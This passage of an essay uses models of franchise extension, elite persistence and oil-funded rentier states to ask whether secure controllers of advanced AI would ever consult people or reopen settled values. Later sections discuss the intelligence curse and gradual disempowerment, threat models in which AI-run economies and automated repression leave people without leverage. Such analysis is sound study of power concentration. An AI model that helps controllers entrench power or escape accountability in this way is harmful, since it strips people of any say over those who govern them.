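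A more general problem is that nobody has measured μ. Historians can judge how secure Francis or the Junkers were only from their words and actions, so it's easy to decide afterwards that rulers who blocked change must have been afraid and that those who didn't must have been secure. If Nicholas turned out to have favored railways, a historian could just reclassify him as secure. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations speculative and ask for proper measures of political competition. The cases show that some rulers opposed industry because they feared revolution, but they are much weaker evidence that very secure rulers allow change.

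According to Wegner, the Austrian emperor also largely ignored economic development because it ranked low among his concerns. He had the resources of a large empire and felt little need for growth. This neglect may be a closer parallel to satisfied controllers than Francis's fear of revolution.

### From industry to values

Acemoglu and Robinson's model is about economic change. They don't apply it to debates about values, so doing that here is an inference. The secure ruler in their model allows industry because it brings in more tax. Without that gain, α is 1 for the ruler, and the bottom row of the table changes from 1.10 against 1.00 to 1.00 against 1.00. The ruler then has no reason either to block the change or to begin it.

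Fully secure controllers would probably have little to gain or lose from a debate about values. It might be very good for other people, animals or digital minds, but it wouldn't obviously make the controllers richer, and they would already have more than they could use. They would also have little reason to forbid other people from holding one. But the model leaves out the drawbacks of change itself, and a real deliberation would take time and stir up quarrels. When the two options are otherwise equal, even a small burden or a mild status quo bias is enough to favor doing nothing. Under the model, settled values are therefore more likely to stay closed through neglect than through prohibition, provided that the controllers don't care about the answers for their own sake.

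That conclusion depends on the controllers being secure after the change as well as before it. Industry didn't give anyone a legal right to dismiss the king, but reopening settled values could remove the controllers from their position. Their chance of surviving it would therefore be less than 100%. When α is 1, the limit of 1/α is also 1, so they would refuse to take any risk. They could still allow seminars, free speech and consultations while refusing to be bound by the outcome.

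Controllers might therefore accept binding deliberation on some subjects but not others. Deciding to treat farm animals better would hardly threaten their position, so a modest reason could be enough for them to hold that debate. A debate about who should give AI systems their orders would threaten their position directly. To get the easier questions reopened, people might have to make the large concession of leaving the controllers' position out of the debate.

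Competition could give a ruler a reason to hold a deliberation on settled values, but only if the citizens want one. A ruler with no advantage over rivals has a 50% chance of survival after giving the citizens what they want and a lower chance after refusing, so such a ruler would agree to the deliberation even if it brought in no revenue.

Under the model, prohibition also seems most likely when controllers are partly secure and afraid, like the ruler in the middle row. They may well pass through this stage before becoming fully secure, and could restrict debate about AI then for the usual political reasons. The fear might pass within a few years, but by then the restrictions would be part of the status quo, and the controllers would have no strong reason to lift them.

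### Keeping power after the rules change

Even if the controllers agree to a deliberation and give it formal authority, they might still get their way. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006 working paper; final version 2008) distinguishes de jure power, which comes from institutions such as the right to vote, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise.

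In this model, landowners and workers compete in each period over whether the labour market will be free or will keep wages down. Democracy gives the workers an advantage, and the landowners spend more on lobbying, bribery or armed men to offset it. In the simplest version, the extra spending cancels the workers' advantage, and low-wage rules are as likely under democracy as under dictatorship. In another version, where political institutions are harder to change than economic ones, low-wage rules are more likely under democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson call this a captured democracy.

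Their main example is the American South after the Civil War. Slavery ended, but the planters kept their land. In five counties of western Alabama, 101 of the 236 members of the 1850 planter elite were still in it in 1870. The war and emancipation seem to have had little effect on this turnover, since only 110 had remained even by 1860. Planters used vagrancy laws, Klan violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to hold down Black workers' wages and keep them from voting, and the low-wage plantation economy survived until the mid-twentieth century.

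Controllers who convened an assembly on values could also keep a good deal of de facto power. They would still own the computers, and the assembly's members might rely on the controllers' AI systems for information and advice. The assembly could then reach conclusions that suited the controllers without anyone breaking a rule.

In the model, democracy can also become permanent if it gives workers an advantage too large for the landowners to offset. A strong assembly might therefore succeed where a weak one would only provoke more lobbying. Elites also fight less when they have less to lose. The southern system broke down partly because of the civil rights movement and federal law, and partly because planters had less use for cheap labour as Black workers left for the North and machines took over the cotton harvest. Controllers would have little use for cheap human labour either, but they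 might fight to keep their AI workers if digital minds turned out to have rights.

Landowners can keep up this spending partly because there are few of them, a point that Acemoglu and Robinson take from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson argued that small groups organise more easily than large ones. If a rule is worth $1 million a year to five firms, each gains $200,000 and has good reason to help defend it. If abolishing the rule would save a million people $2 each, the public would gain twice as much as the firms would lose, but hardly anyone would campaign to save $2.

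Olson's *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) added that such groups accumulate in stable societies and slow the adoption of new technologies and methods. War or occupation can destroy the groups, which is how Olson explained why West Germany and Japan grew so much faster than Britain after 1945. Other economists have pointed out that countries rebuilding from ruin tend to grow fast anyway. If Olson was right, though, a long peaceful period before the long reflection would give people plenty of time to organise around whatever values were in force.

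Acemoglu and Robinson disagree with Olson about who blocks change. They argue that people who expect to lose money from a change but keep their political power can use that power to claim a share of the gains, so the main opponents are those who would lose power. The British landowners fit this view. But fully secure controllers with nothing to gain or lose from a debate would have little reason to resist pressure from either side, so the organised groups around them, such as firms and officials who do well under the present rules, could easily decide the outcome.

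## What happens to reform when nobody can threaten the rulers?

Even if secure controllers have no reason of their own to reopen settled values, other people might be able to force them to. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, elites in most Western countries extended the right to vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that the elites did this to prevent revolution. If they are right, controllers whom nobody can overthrow would lack the motive behind some of the largest peaceful transfers of power in history.

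### Why the poor wanted more than money

Acemoglu and Robinson imagine a rich elite that governs a poor majority. The poor can overthrow the elite and seize the country's capital, but the fighting destroys some or all of it. In some periods, such as a slump or the aftermath of a lost war, enough capital would survive to leave the poor better off. In quiet periods a revolution would destroy everything, so nobody attempts one. Both sides know which kind of period they are in.

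In the model, the elite moves first. It can do nothing, tax itself and give the money to the poor, or give the poor the vote. The poor then decide whether to revolt. Once they have the vote, they set the taxes, and by assumption the elite can never take the vote back.

The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it will make some concession to avoid one. It would rather pay the poor than share power, because it can stop paying when the danger has passed. But the poor know the elite will have no reason to keep paying in the next quiet period, so they can't rely on its promises. Giving the poor the vote solves this problem because they then control taxes in quiet periods too. In the terms Acemoglu and Robinson use elsewhere, this turns de facto power, which may last a few months, into de jure power, which usually lasts much longer.

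It follows, surprisingly, that the poor will hold out for the vote when they can rarely threaten the elite. A promise of money is then worth little to them, because the elite will seldom have to keep it. If the poor can threaten the elite in most periods, the elite will have to pay in most periods, and the poor can rely on that without having the vote.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century while Britain and France extended the vote. German men over 25 could already vote by then, but parliament could not appoint ministers, and a Prussian oligarchy governed in practice. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a recent paper on how capitalism survives its crises, notes that the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced social insurance to compete with the socialists while banning their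 party. It also describes the welfare state as a way for elites to commit themselves, since benefits that people hold by right are hard to withdraw. Elites can therefore make a binding concession without extending the vote.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has 1 unit of capital, which produces 1 unit of income in each period. The poor are 80% of the population and own a fifth of the capital. If the population is also 1, each poor person has an income of 0.25 and each rich person an income of 4. Owners can hide their capital from the tax collector, but it then produces only half as much, so the highest tax worth setting is 50%. People value income in the next period at 0.9 of the same income now, and 40% of the capital would survive a revolution.

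| Outcome | Each poor person's income per period | Each rich person's income per period |
|---|---|---|
| No concession | 0.25 | 4 |
| Revolution | 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5 | 0 |
| The vote | 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.625 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

With the vote, the poor set a tax of 50%. Everyone keeps half their income and receives an equal share of the revenue, 0.5 each. The poor therefore prefer the vote to a revolution, and a revolution to getting neither.

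Now suppose the elite keeps power and pays the same transfers only when the poor threaten it. A poor person gets 0.625 in those periods and 0.25 in the others. If q is the chance of a threat in any period, this arrangement is worth the same to the poor as a steady income of

0.625 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 0.375.

The poor accept the elite's best offer if it is worth at least 0.5, which requires q, the chance of a threat in any period, to be about 0.63 or more. With a threat in eight periods out of ten, the best offer is worth 0.56. The elite keeps power, and a tax of about 41% in the threatened periods is enough to prevent revolt. With a threat in one period out of ten, the best offer is worth only 0.32, and the elite has to give the poor the vote.

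The result also depends on how much survives a revolution. If the surviving share falls from 0.4 to 0.2, each of the poor would get 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, which they already have. At or below a surviving share of 0.2, the poor never gain by revolting, so the elite concedes nothing however often the poor organise. Something similar could happen in an economy run on AI systems that obeyed only their controllers. Rebels might capture the buildings but be unable to make anything work.

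Nearly complete security therefore has very different results from complete security. In the example, poor people who can threaten the rulers only once in a hundred periods still win a permanent share of power when that chance comes, but they win nothing if it never comes. On this reasoning, if people could see that AI was about to end their ability to resist, they should refuse temporary benefits and insist on something binding while they still could. For the poor in the example, a one-off payment is worth the same as a steady income of about 0.29, while a revolution would give them 0.5.

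The concession would also have to outlast the threat that produced it, and France shows that it may not. The revolution of 1848 brought universal male suffrage. In 1850 new restrictions took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon's coup followed a year later. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote is permanent, arguing that once people can vote and have formed parties, it is hard to shut them out again. Controllers with much more power than any party might not find it hard.

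They also assume that the poor act together. In their model, anyone who stays at home during the revolution gets none of the proceeds, which removes the temptation to let others do the fighting. Real revolts are harder to organise, so the model probably overstates how much pressure a discontented majority can apply.

### The corrected result

The original result contained a mistake, which Acemoglu and Robinson addressed in *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018). Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), give the current version.

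The mistake concerns what the poor expect if the elite refuses them the vote. If they expect to get it the next time they pose a threat, they may accept a transfer now and wait, because the vote is worth so much to them. The elite can then put off reform. But if it always does so, the poor have nothing to wait for, and they revolt. When threats are moderately frequent, the only equilibrium is one in which both sides act partly at random.

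In the example, this changes the outcome over a wide range:

| Chance of a threat in each period | Original result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.145 | The vote | The vote |
| About 0.145 to 0.63 | The vote | Sometimes the vote, sometimes a transfer and a risk of revolution |
| Above about 0.63 | Transfers | Transfers |

If q is 0.3, for instance, the elite gives up power about one time in three when the poor threaten it. When it refuses, the poor revolt about 9% of the time. So elites in this middle range take a risk, and some lose everything. The result for rulers who face no threat does not change.

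*Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020), a published comment on the correction, treats democratisation as a matter of degree. This is closer to what happened in Britain, where only 813,000 people could vote after the Reform Act of 1832 and about 23 million could not. Treating it this way also removes the gamble from the example. An elite that can hand over part of its power will offer just enough to make revolt not worth the trouble. The poor then gain nothing by waiting, because the next offer would also be no better for them than a revolution.

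Suppose the elite gives the poor the right to set taxes in some fraction of the quiet periods. To prevent revolt, that fraction must be about 59% if q is 0.1, 47% if q is 0.3 and 26% if q is 0.5. If q is above 0.63, it is zero. The original lesson therefore still holds, but as a gradual relationship in which the elite has to give away more power when a threat comes if such threats are rarer.

### When force is cheaper than sharing power

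An elite can also respond to a threat with force. Acemoglu's slides add this option by letting the elite pay a fraction of everyone's income to make revolution impossible for one period.

In the example, force is very attractive to the elite when threats are rare. Giving the poor the vote reduces a rich person's income from 4 to 2.5 in every period from then on, while repression costs something only when a threat arises. With a threat in one period out of ten, the elite would choose force even if repression used up all its income in each threatened period, since that would still be worth the same as a steady income of 3.24. Rare threats make promises of money worthless, so the poor hold out for the vote, but rare threats also mean the elite loses little income by refusing.

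Rulers therefore grant the vote only if repression would do them great harm or is likely to fail. Repression often carried those risks in the past because it depended on soldiers who might change sides. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that difficulty for the controllers of AI. Reform could then become unlikely long before the controllers were so secure that nobody would think of resisting.

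Acemoglu also finds that the elite is more willing to use force when inequality is high, since the poor would then vote for higher taxes. When inequality is low, the poor don't find a revolution worthwhile. In the model, democracy therefore emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality. If the controllers owned nearly everything, inequality would be well above that range.

### Did fear produce the vote?

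Some of Acemoglu and Robinson's best historical evidence comes from the failure of reform in Britain in the 1850s. The politician Lord John Russell tried several times to give the vote to better-off workers, partly to prevent a revival of radicalism, but the House of Commons was mostly hostile because its members saw no need for reform. Parliament passed a reform in 1867, after a sharp economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park, and the electorate grew from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

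*Why did the West extend the franchise?* relies partly, for the 1832 Act, on the words of the prime minister, Earl Grey, who told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The economist Martin Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that the paper misinterprets Grey's statements and presents the evidence with errors. Politicians' speeches are weak evidence of motive anyway, since a minister who wants to win over frightened conservatives will talk about revolution.

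Toke Aidt and Raphael Franck provide evidence that doesn't depend on what Grey meant. They asked whether places near the Swing riots, a rural uprising between the elections of 1830 and 1831, were more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. Because those places might already have been more radical, Aidt and Franck used the road network, along which the riots spread from village to village, to isolate differences in exposure that had nothing to do with local politics. Summarising the result in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues say that without the riots, the two parties that favoured reform would not have won a majority, and the process would probably have stopped.

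In this case the riots frightened the small number of existing voters into voting differently in the 1831 election, and their votes changed Parliament. Controllers who answered to nobody would face no equivalent group of voters.

The main test for Europe as a whole is Aidt and Jensen's *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), which covers 1820 to 1938. Nobody can directly observe how threatened a government feels, so Aidt and Jensen used revolutions in other countries as a substitute measure. News of a revolution abroad could encourage radicals at home and alarm their rulers. In March 1848, for example, the king of Denmark watched revolution spread across central Europe and offered reform to the crowds outside his palace before they turned violent.

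Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events and used the 16 largest in their main analysis. In some versions they gave more weight to events in countries that were nearby or had a similar language. In 12 Western European countries, each additional revolution abroad was associated with an increase of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. Because countries seldom took the vote back, they estimate a long-run effect of around 30 points. In a separate analysis of when reforms happened in a larger group of countries, they found that a revolution abroad raised the odds of a reform by 75%.

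One objection is that liberal ideas might have caused both the revolutions and the reforms. To test this, Aidt and Jensen counted each country's liberal writers and politicians from a list of 371 that included John Stuart Mill and Victor Hugo. These counts had no clear effect on the franchise, and the effect of revolutions abroad remained. When they also allowed for anything that affected all of Europe in a given year, the estimated effect of revolutions fell a little and in one version became only marginally significant. This test is demanding because the big revolutions came in a few years, so allowing for Europe-wide effects in those years leaves little to compare.

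Imitation is harder to rule out. In the analysis of timing, reforms in other countries also made reform at home more likely, and the estimated effect of revolutions shrank but didn't disappear. Aidt and Jensen's theory is that rulers see a reform abroad as a warning of a danger they share. But some rulers may simply have copied their neighbours, and that could still happen among several secure controllers if one of them reformed first.

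Aidt and Leon found a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007. They used droughts to isolate the effect of riots, since a drought can cause unrest but is not itself a political event. Riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. Aidt and colleagues add that such shocks probably lead to reform only if a country's economy and society have already brought it close.

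These studies compare rulers who faced more danger with rulers who faced less, but they don't test the odder claim that frequent threats lead to less power-sharing than rare ones. Paul Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger tested it in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (2018). Three years after Russia freed its serfs in 1861, the government set up local assemblies and gave peasants a share of the seats that varied by district. Dower and his co-authors compared those shares with the frequency of peasant unrest in the preceding years. Because records of unrest are incomplete and unrest has many causes, they also used each district's history of serfdom and religious divisions to estimate how prone its peasants were to revolt.

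Peasants received fewer seats in the new assemblies in Russian districts with more frequent unrest, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts. But later spending did not fit the model's explanation that seats served as a commitment to help the peasants. The government might have had a simpler motive, such as keeping troublesome peasants out of the assemblies.

The political economist Roger Congleton, whom Aidt and colleagues quote, doubts the whole approach. He points out that European countries adopted liberal reforms through their existing constitutional rules, that many reforms did not follow a large revolt, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect. Fear could still explain the first point, since frightened parliaments also pass laws in the normal way. The other two suggest that fear was not always necessary for reform or always enough to produce it. If so, controllers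 who had nothing to fear might still share power.

### A change of heart

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the timing of reform counts against the idea that elites extended the vote because they came to think it was unfair to withhold it. The ideas of Rousseau and Thomas Paine had spread through Europe by the early nineteenth century, so it is hard to see why they would have persuaded the elites of Germany and Sweden so much later than those of Britain and France. Industrialisation, inequality and unrest fit the dates better.

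Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that rulers extended the vote to avoid revolution, make an exception for women. British women won the vote in two stages, in 1918 and 1928, after a campaign that included bombings. Emmeline Pankhurst, one of its leaders, said that Parliament never reformed anything unless it was terrorised. But Acemoglu and Robinson don't think the campaign ever threatened revolution, and they attribute the result mostly to changed attitudes. They reason that moral arguments could matter more because votes for women would not move much money from rich to poor.

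Controllers who cannot be overthrown could still have a change of heart, since that doesn't depend on a threat. If votes for women are a guide, this would be most likely on questions where the controllers have little to lose, such as the treatment of animals. But the women's vote is only one case, and women still had to campaign for decades.

### Quarrels at the top

Members of the elite may also extend the vote to gain an advantage over one another. In 1866 a British Liberal government proposed a modest extension of the franchise and fell when the bill failed. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli, who had opposed the bill, passed a more radical one the next year, perhaps hoping the new voters would be grateful.

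If that was the plan, it was a poor one, because the 1867 Act increased the number of voters by 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong, and by 145% in the towns, where they were weak. The Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think that both parties had come to see reform as inevitable and that each wanted to write it. They also say that between 1859 and 1865 the Liberal prime minister, Lord Palmerston, and the Conservative leader, Lord Derby, colluded to keep the subject out of Parliament. A small group of controllers could easily make the same kind of agreement.

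Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico give a more precise account in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004). They argue that most members of an elite can gain from a wider franchise because it changes what politicians must offer. In a simplified example, 100 people have the vote and each pays 1 in tax. A politician can spend the 100 on clean water, which is worth 1.5 to every voter, or on favours for a bare majority. Favours win the election because 51 voters get 1.96 each. But nobody knows who will be in the next majority, so on average a voter can expect only about 1.

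If another 100 people get the vote, a majority is 101, favours are worth only 0.99 each, and clean water wins. The original voters are better off, although nobody has threatened them. Lizzeri and Persico apply the idea to nineteenth-century Britain, where the growing towns badly needed water and sewers.

If there were several secure controllers and they wasted a lot of effort on winning one another's support with favours, they might let in more people to end the practice. But they would need to add only enough people to make the favours impractical, which is very different from consulting humanity. They would also have to want something that favours could not provide, such as clean water, and people with almost unlimited resources may already have all they need of it. This reason for sharing power would not apply to a single controller, who has no colleagues to bribe.

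Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that the main demand for representation came from people who were newly rich but had no political power, such as industrialists in a state run by landowners. These people feared that the government would seize their property and wanted a say to protect it. On this account, rising income inequality can favour democracy because it is a sign that a new wealthy group is emerging.

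The mechanism requires somebody outside the government who is strong enough to bargain, but not an uprising by the poor. There may be many such outsiders during the transition to advanced AI, including the owners of companies that fall behind and the governments of smaller states. Once the controllers could take what they wanted or make everything themselves, a rich outsider would have no more influence than a poor one.

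### Rulers who needed their people

Some theories treat the vote as part of a trade. *Political exchange and the voting franchise* describes how rulers and subjects can both gain if rulers share power in return for help with goods that everybody uses. *Dynamic Enfranchisement* models an elite that can widen the electorate gradually and does so only when citizens' private decisions benefit those in power. Citizens who save, work hard or stay peaceful are useful to a ruler, and they may do more of all three if they have a vote.

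War can create the same kind of need. The political scientists Chitralekha Basu and Carles Boix, with several co-authors (2022), conclude that the First World War and declining inequality were crucial to democratisation in Britain, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise the unrest that rising inequality caused. Elites have less to fear from poor voters when a country is more equal, and they have a reason to keep those voters loyal when they need a mass army. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to reform.

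Controllers with AI workers and autonomous weapons would not need labour, taxes or soldiers, so most of these trades would lapse. The one most likely to survive is a trade for knowledge. *Information Aggregation, Growth, and Franchise Extension* models an elite that voluntarily widens the electorate because a larger one makes fewer mistakes. The elite has to share the gains with more people, which limits how far it will extend the vote, but sharing would matter less to controllers who already had plenty.

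AI systems could replace voters as a source of advice on most practical matters. They might be a poorer substitute on questions of value, where the controllers would also need to know how other people see their own lives. But the controllers could learn that from surveys and conversations without giving anyone else the power to decide.

### Reform by mistake

All these accounts assume that rulers knew what they were doing. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, thinks they usually did not. He examined every democratisation since 1800 and asked whether the rulers had chosen to share power. He considered five reasons they might have done so: to prevent revolution, to motivate people to fight, to get governments to provide public goods, to outbid rivals or to limit violence between factions. Together these may help to explain up to about a third of the cases.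 In more than two-thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their hold on power.

Fear of revolution therefore accounts for only part of a third of the cases. These shares depend on Treisman's reading of what rulers intended, which is often hard to establish, and his *Online Appendix* reports a check of the coding on only 14 randomly chosen cases. The results also don't mean that threats were unimportant, since a ruler who loses power by mistakenly ignoring unrest faced a real threat.

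According to Treisman's working paper, common mistakes include calling elections and starting military conflicts. In Greece in 1974, the ruling officers backed a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and the regime in Athens collapsed within days. Such a mistake brings down rulers only if somebody else can take advantage of it. Controllers without military rivals could not lose a war, and they could ignore the result if they lost an election.

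Treisman also describes rulers who began limited reforms and lost control of them, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union, and others who chose a successor without realising that he favoured democracy. Secure controllers could still misjudge a successor, because he would inherit their power without having to overthrow anyone. They could lose control of a reform only if they had given up some power that they couldn't take back. An AI system that could predict how a reform would develop and detect what a potential successor really believed would make both mistakes less likely.

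## Do governments that live on resource income stop consulting their people?

Nobody yet controls an economy that can run without human labour, but some governments have come close to not needing their people's taxes. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Libya and several of their neighbours have at times earned more than half of their revenue from oil. If people gained a say in government because they paid for it, these countries should show what happens when people stop paying.

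Political scientists call a country whose government lives on resource income a rentier state. A rent here is income far above the cost of producing what is sold. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, traces the current use of the term to Hussein Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied it to states that receive substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi, who edited the standard book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani in 1987, added that the money must go directly to the state and that only a few people take part in generating it. Oil fits this definition well, but coffee and rice don't, because many people grow them and the buyers mostly pay private sellers.

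### Why oil might make rulers stop asking

The best-known explanation is that rulers who don't tax people have less need to bargain with them, and their subjects have less reason to ask how the money is spent. In early modern England and France, demands for representation grew out of kings' attempts to raise money. Charles I governed England without a parliament from 1629 to 1640, then called one because he needed to pay for a war against the Scots. He might never have called it if he'd had enough income from a resource such as oil.

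Experts on the Middle East disagree about whether this happens there. Laurie Brand argued that pressure for representation grew in Jordan in the 1980s after foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxes in the region had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, but the rebels hadn't asked for democracy.

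Governments can also use oil money to reduce the pressure for democracy. Several scholars argue that Saudi Arabia and Libya did this through their spending, and that Mexico's oil boom of the 1970s helped to keep one party in power. A rich government can also crowd out groups that might organise against it. The political scientist Kiren Chaudhry claims that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civic institutions and set up their own. Ruth First, who studied Libya, found no consistent policy of this kind there, but state businesses left little room for an independent middle class.

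If people still want a say, the government can pay for soldiers and police. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

The last explanation is social. On one view, countries become democratic because economic growth brings education and skilled work, which make people better at organising and harder to replace. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart remarked that if wealth were enough, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. Oil can make a country rich without bringing its people more education or skilled work.

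### Does oil keep autocrats in power?

Ross tested these ideas on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and asked whether its oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. A state as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria would lose about 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not, which fits the theory.

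Oil harmed democracy most in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers an oil field worth $10 billion a year. Its predicted democracy score falls by 0.93 if income per person starts at $800, but by only 0.16 if it starts at $8,000, because the oil is then a much smaller share of the economy.

Ross found less support for the particular explanations. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17% when he added taxes to the model, by 7% when he added government spending, and by 6% when he added military spending. These crude tests suggest that the missing bargain over taxes explains only a small part of oil's effect. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared after two or three years. Ross infers that people respond to a tax rise straight away or not at all. If so, new demands for money prompt people to ask for a say, and controllers who never needed money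 would not make such demands.

Much of the oil effect might also reflect where the oil is. The effect fell by about 40% when Ross allowed for anything distinctive about the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, and by about 60% when he singled out the Arabian Peninsula, though it remained statistically significant. Some critics attribute the whole pattern to historical accidents in the Middle East and North Africa. More worryingly, Ross reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he used only changes within each country over time.

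Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built on that kind of comparison in 2011. They argued that oil states might be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil, so researchers should follow each country over a long period. With data from 1800 to 2006, they found no sign that oil made countries less democratic. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in eight of them and rise in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

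Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They object that the study of 53 countries has no control group. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more. They also point out that most of the 207 years provide no evidence about oil's effects. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and until the 1970s foreign companies took most of the profits in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

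If the theory is right, oil should start to hinder democracy around that time, and it does. The table shows the chance of a transition to democracy in a given year. Oil producers here are countries with at least $100 of oil income per person.

| Period | Countries without oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, a country without oil would have about a 56% chance of a transition within those 22 years, compared with 29% for an oil producer. Countries with more than $500 of oil income per person had a yearly chance of 0.74%, or about 15% over the period.

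The difference also appeared when Andersen and Ross compared countries with their own past and allowed for worldwide trends, but it was modest. When they set the break at 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person was associated with a 1-point fall in a country's democracy score (out of 100) after five years. With the break at 1984, the fall was 4.7 points. They think their method understates the effect because it averages autocracies with democracies, which oil doesn't seem to affect. They admit they can't prove nationalisation was the cause.

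Later reviews only partly agree, despite hundreds of studies. Ross (2015) finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Brooks and Kurtz (2022), in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, consider the question unresolved, partly because researchers measure rents badly. A barrel that costs $5 to extract yields far more rent than one that costs $50, but a measure based on the value of output gives the same figure for both. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, find no consensus that oil harms democracy in general but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. Their *Ballots over Barrels* attributes the threats to democracy in Guyana, a new oil producer, to ethnic division, winner-take-all elections and politicians with little commitment to democratic norms, and not to oil.

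The best-supported conclusion is therefore that oil money helps autocrats stay in power. It doesn't seem to turn established democracies into autocracies. If AI income worked the same way, it would mostly preserve whatever government was in place when the money arrived, so a controller already bound to consult people might keep doing so.

These studies also measure elections and political freedoms, which are not quite the same as consultation. On their scales, an unelected ruler who held a serious public debate about values every year would score lower than a fairly elected government that never raised the subject.

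### When the oil runs down

Oil states give some idea of what happens when rulers start to need their people again. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil output per person peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores moved in line with the average for the group. Fifteen years after it, the scores were about 9 points out of 100 higher than they would have been on that trend. The rise was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, when governments had more oil money to lose.

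The order of events fits the theory. Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10% of national income after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. State violence didn't change much until about ten years after the peak, when it fell sharply. Andersen and colleagues can't tell whether the rulers chose not to crush the protests or were no longer able to.

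The same countries remained much less democratic than those that had never had oil. When oil prices and income fell in the 1980s, some producers became unstable while others hardly changed. Still, depletion has been one of the more reliable ways for people in oil states to gain a say in government. Controllers of AI might never face depletion, because their income would depend on computers, energy and robots, all of which AI systems could help to produce.

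### AI income as oil income

Since 2025 some AI writers have warned of an "intelligence curse". They argue that advanced AI will be more like oil than like the steam engine or the computer, because it takes huge amounts of capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and it will bring in money without most people's work. Governments build schools and courts partly because educated, secure people produce more and pay more tax. Companies treat skilled staff well because they need them. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, governments and companies lose that reason to invest in people.

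These writers expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil, because even an oil state needs people to drill, fight and run its offices, and it has to plan for when the oil runs out. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich democracy. A large rise in that share, as AI companies grew and wages shrank, would be a sign that the curse was taking hold.

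Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a similar danger that could arise without any AI system rebelling or any person seizing power. They say that people influence governments, markets and culture deliberately, as when they vote or boycott a company, but also because these systems can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers to fund it, officials to carry out its decisions and soldiers who might refuse an order. As AI replaces people in these roles, the government needs them less. Their deliberate influence then weakens too, because the government loses less by ignoring a vote or a protest. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to show that governments that don't need their citizens' taxes can become more independent of them.

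They also see a problem with the obvious remedy, which is to tax AI companies and share out the money if people lose their wages. This might solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it, and the state would gain power over them.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a remedy of this kind. They want researchers to study a "token tax", a surcharge on what final customers pay to use AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and companies often charge by the number used. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to pass such a tax early, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. The revenue could pay for pensions and hospitals. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, though, a government that lived on it would still need its citizens' work less than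 one that lives on income tax.

### Providing for people without asking them

Most of this writing is about whether rulers will keep investing in people, not whether they will keep asking people what they value. Oil states show that rulers can do one without the other.

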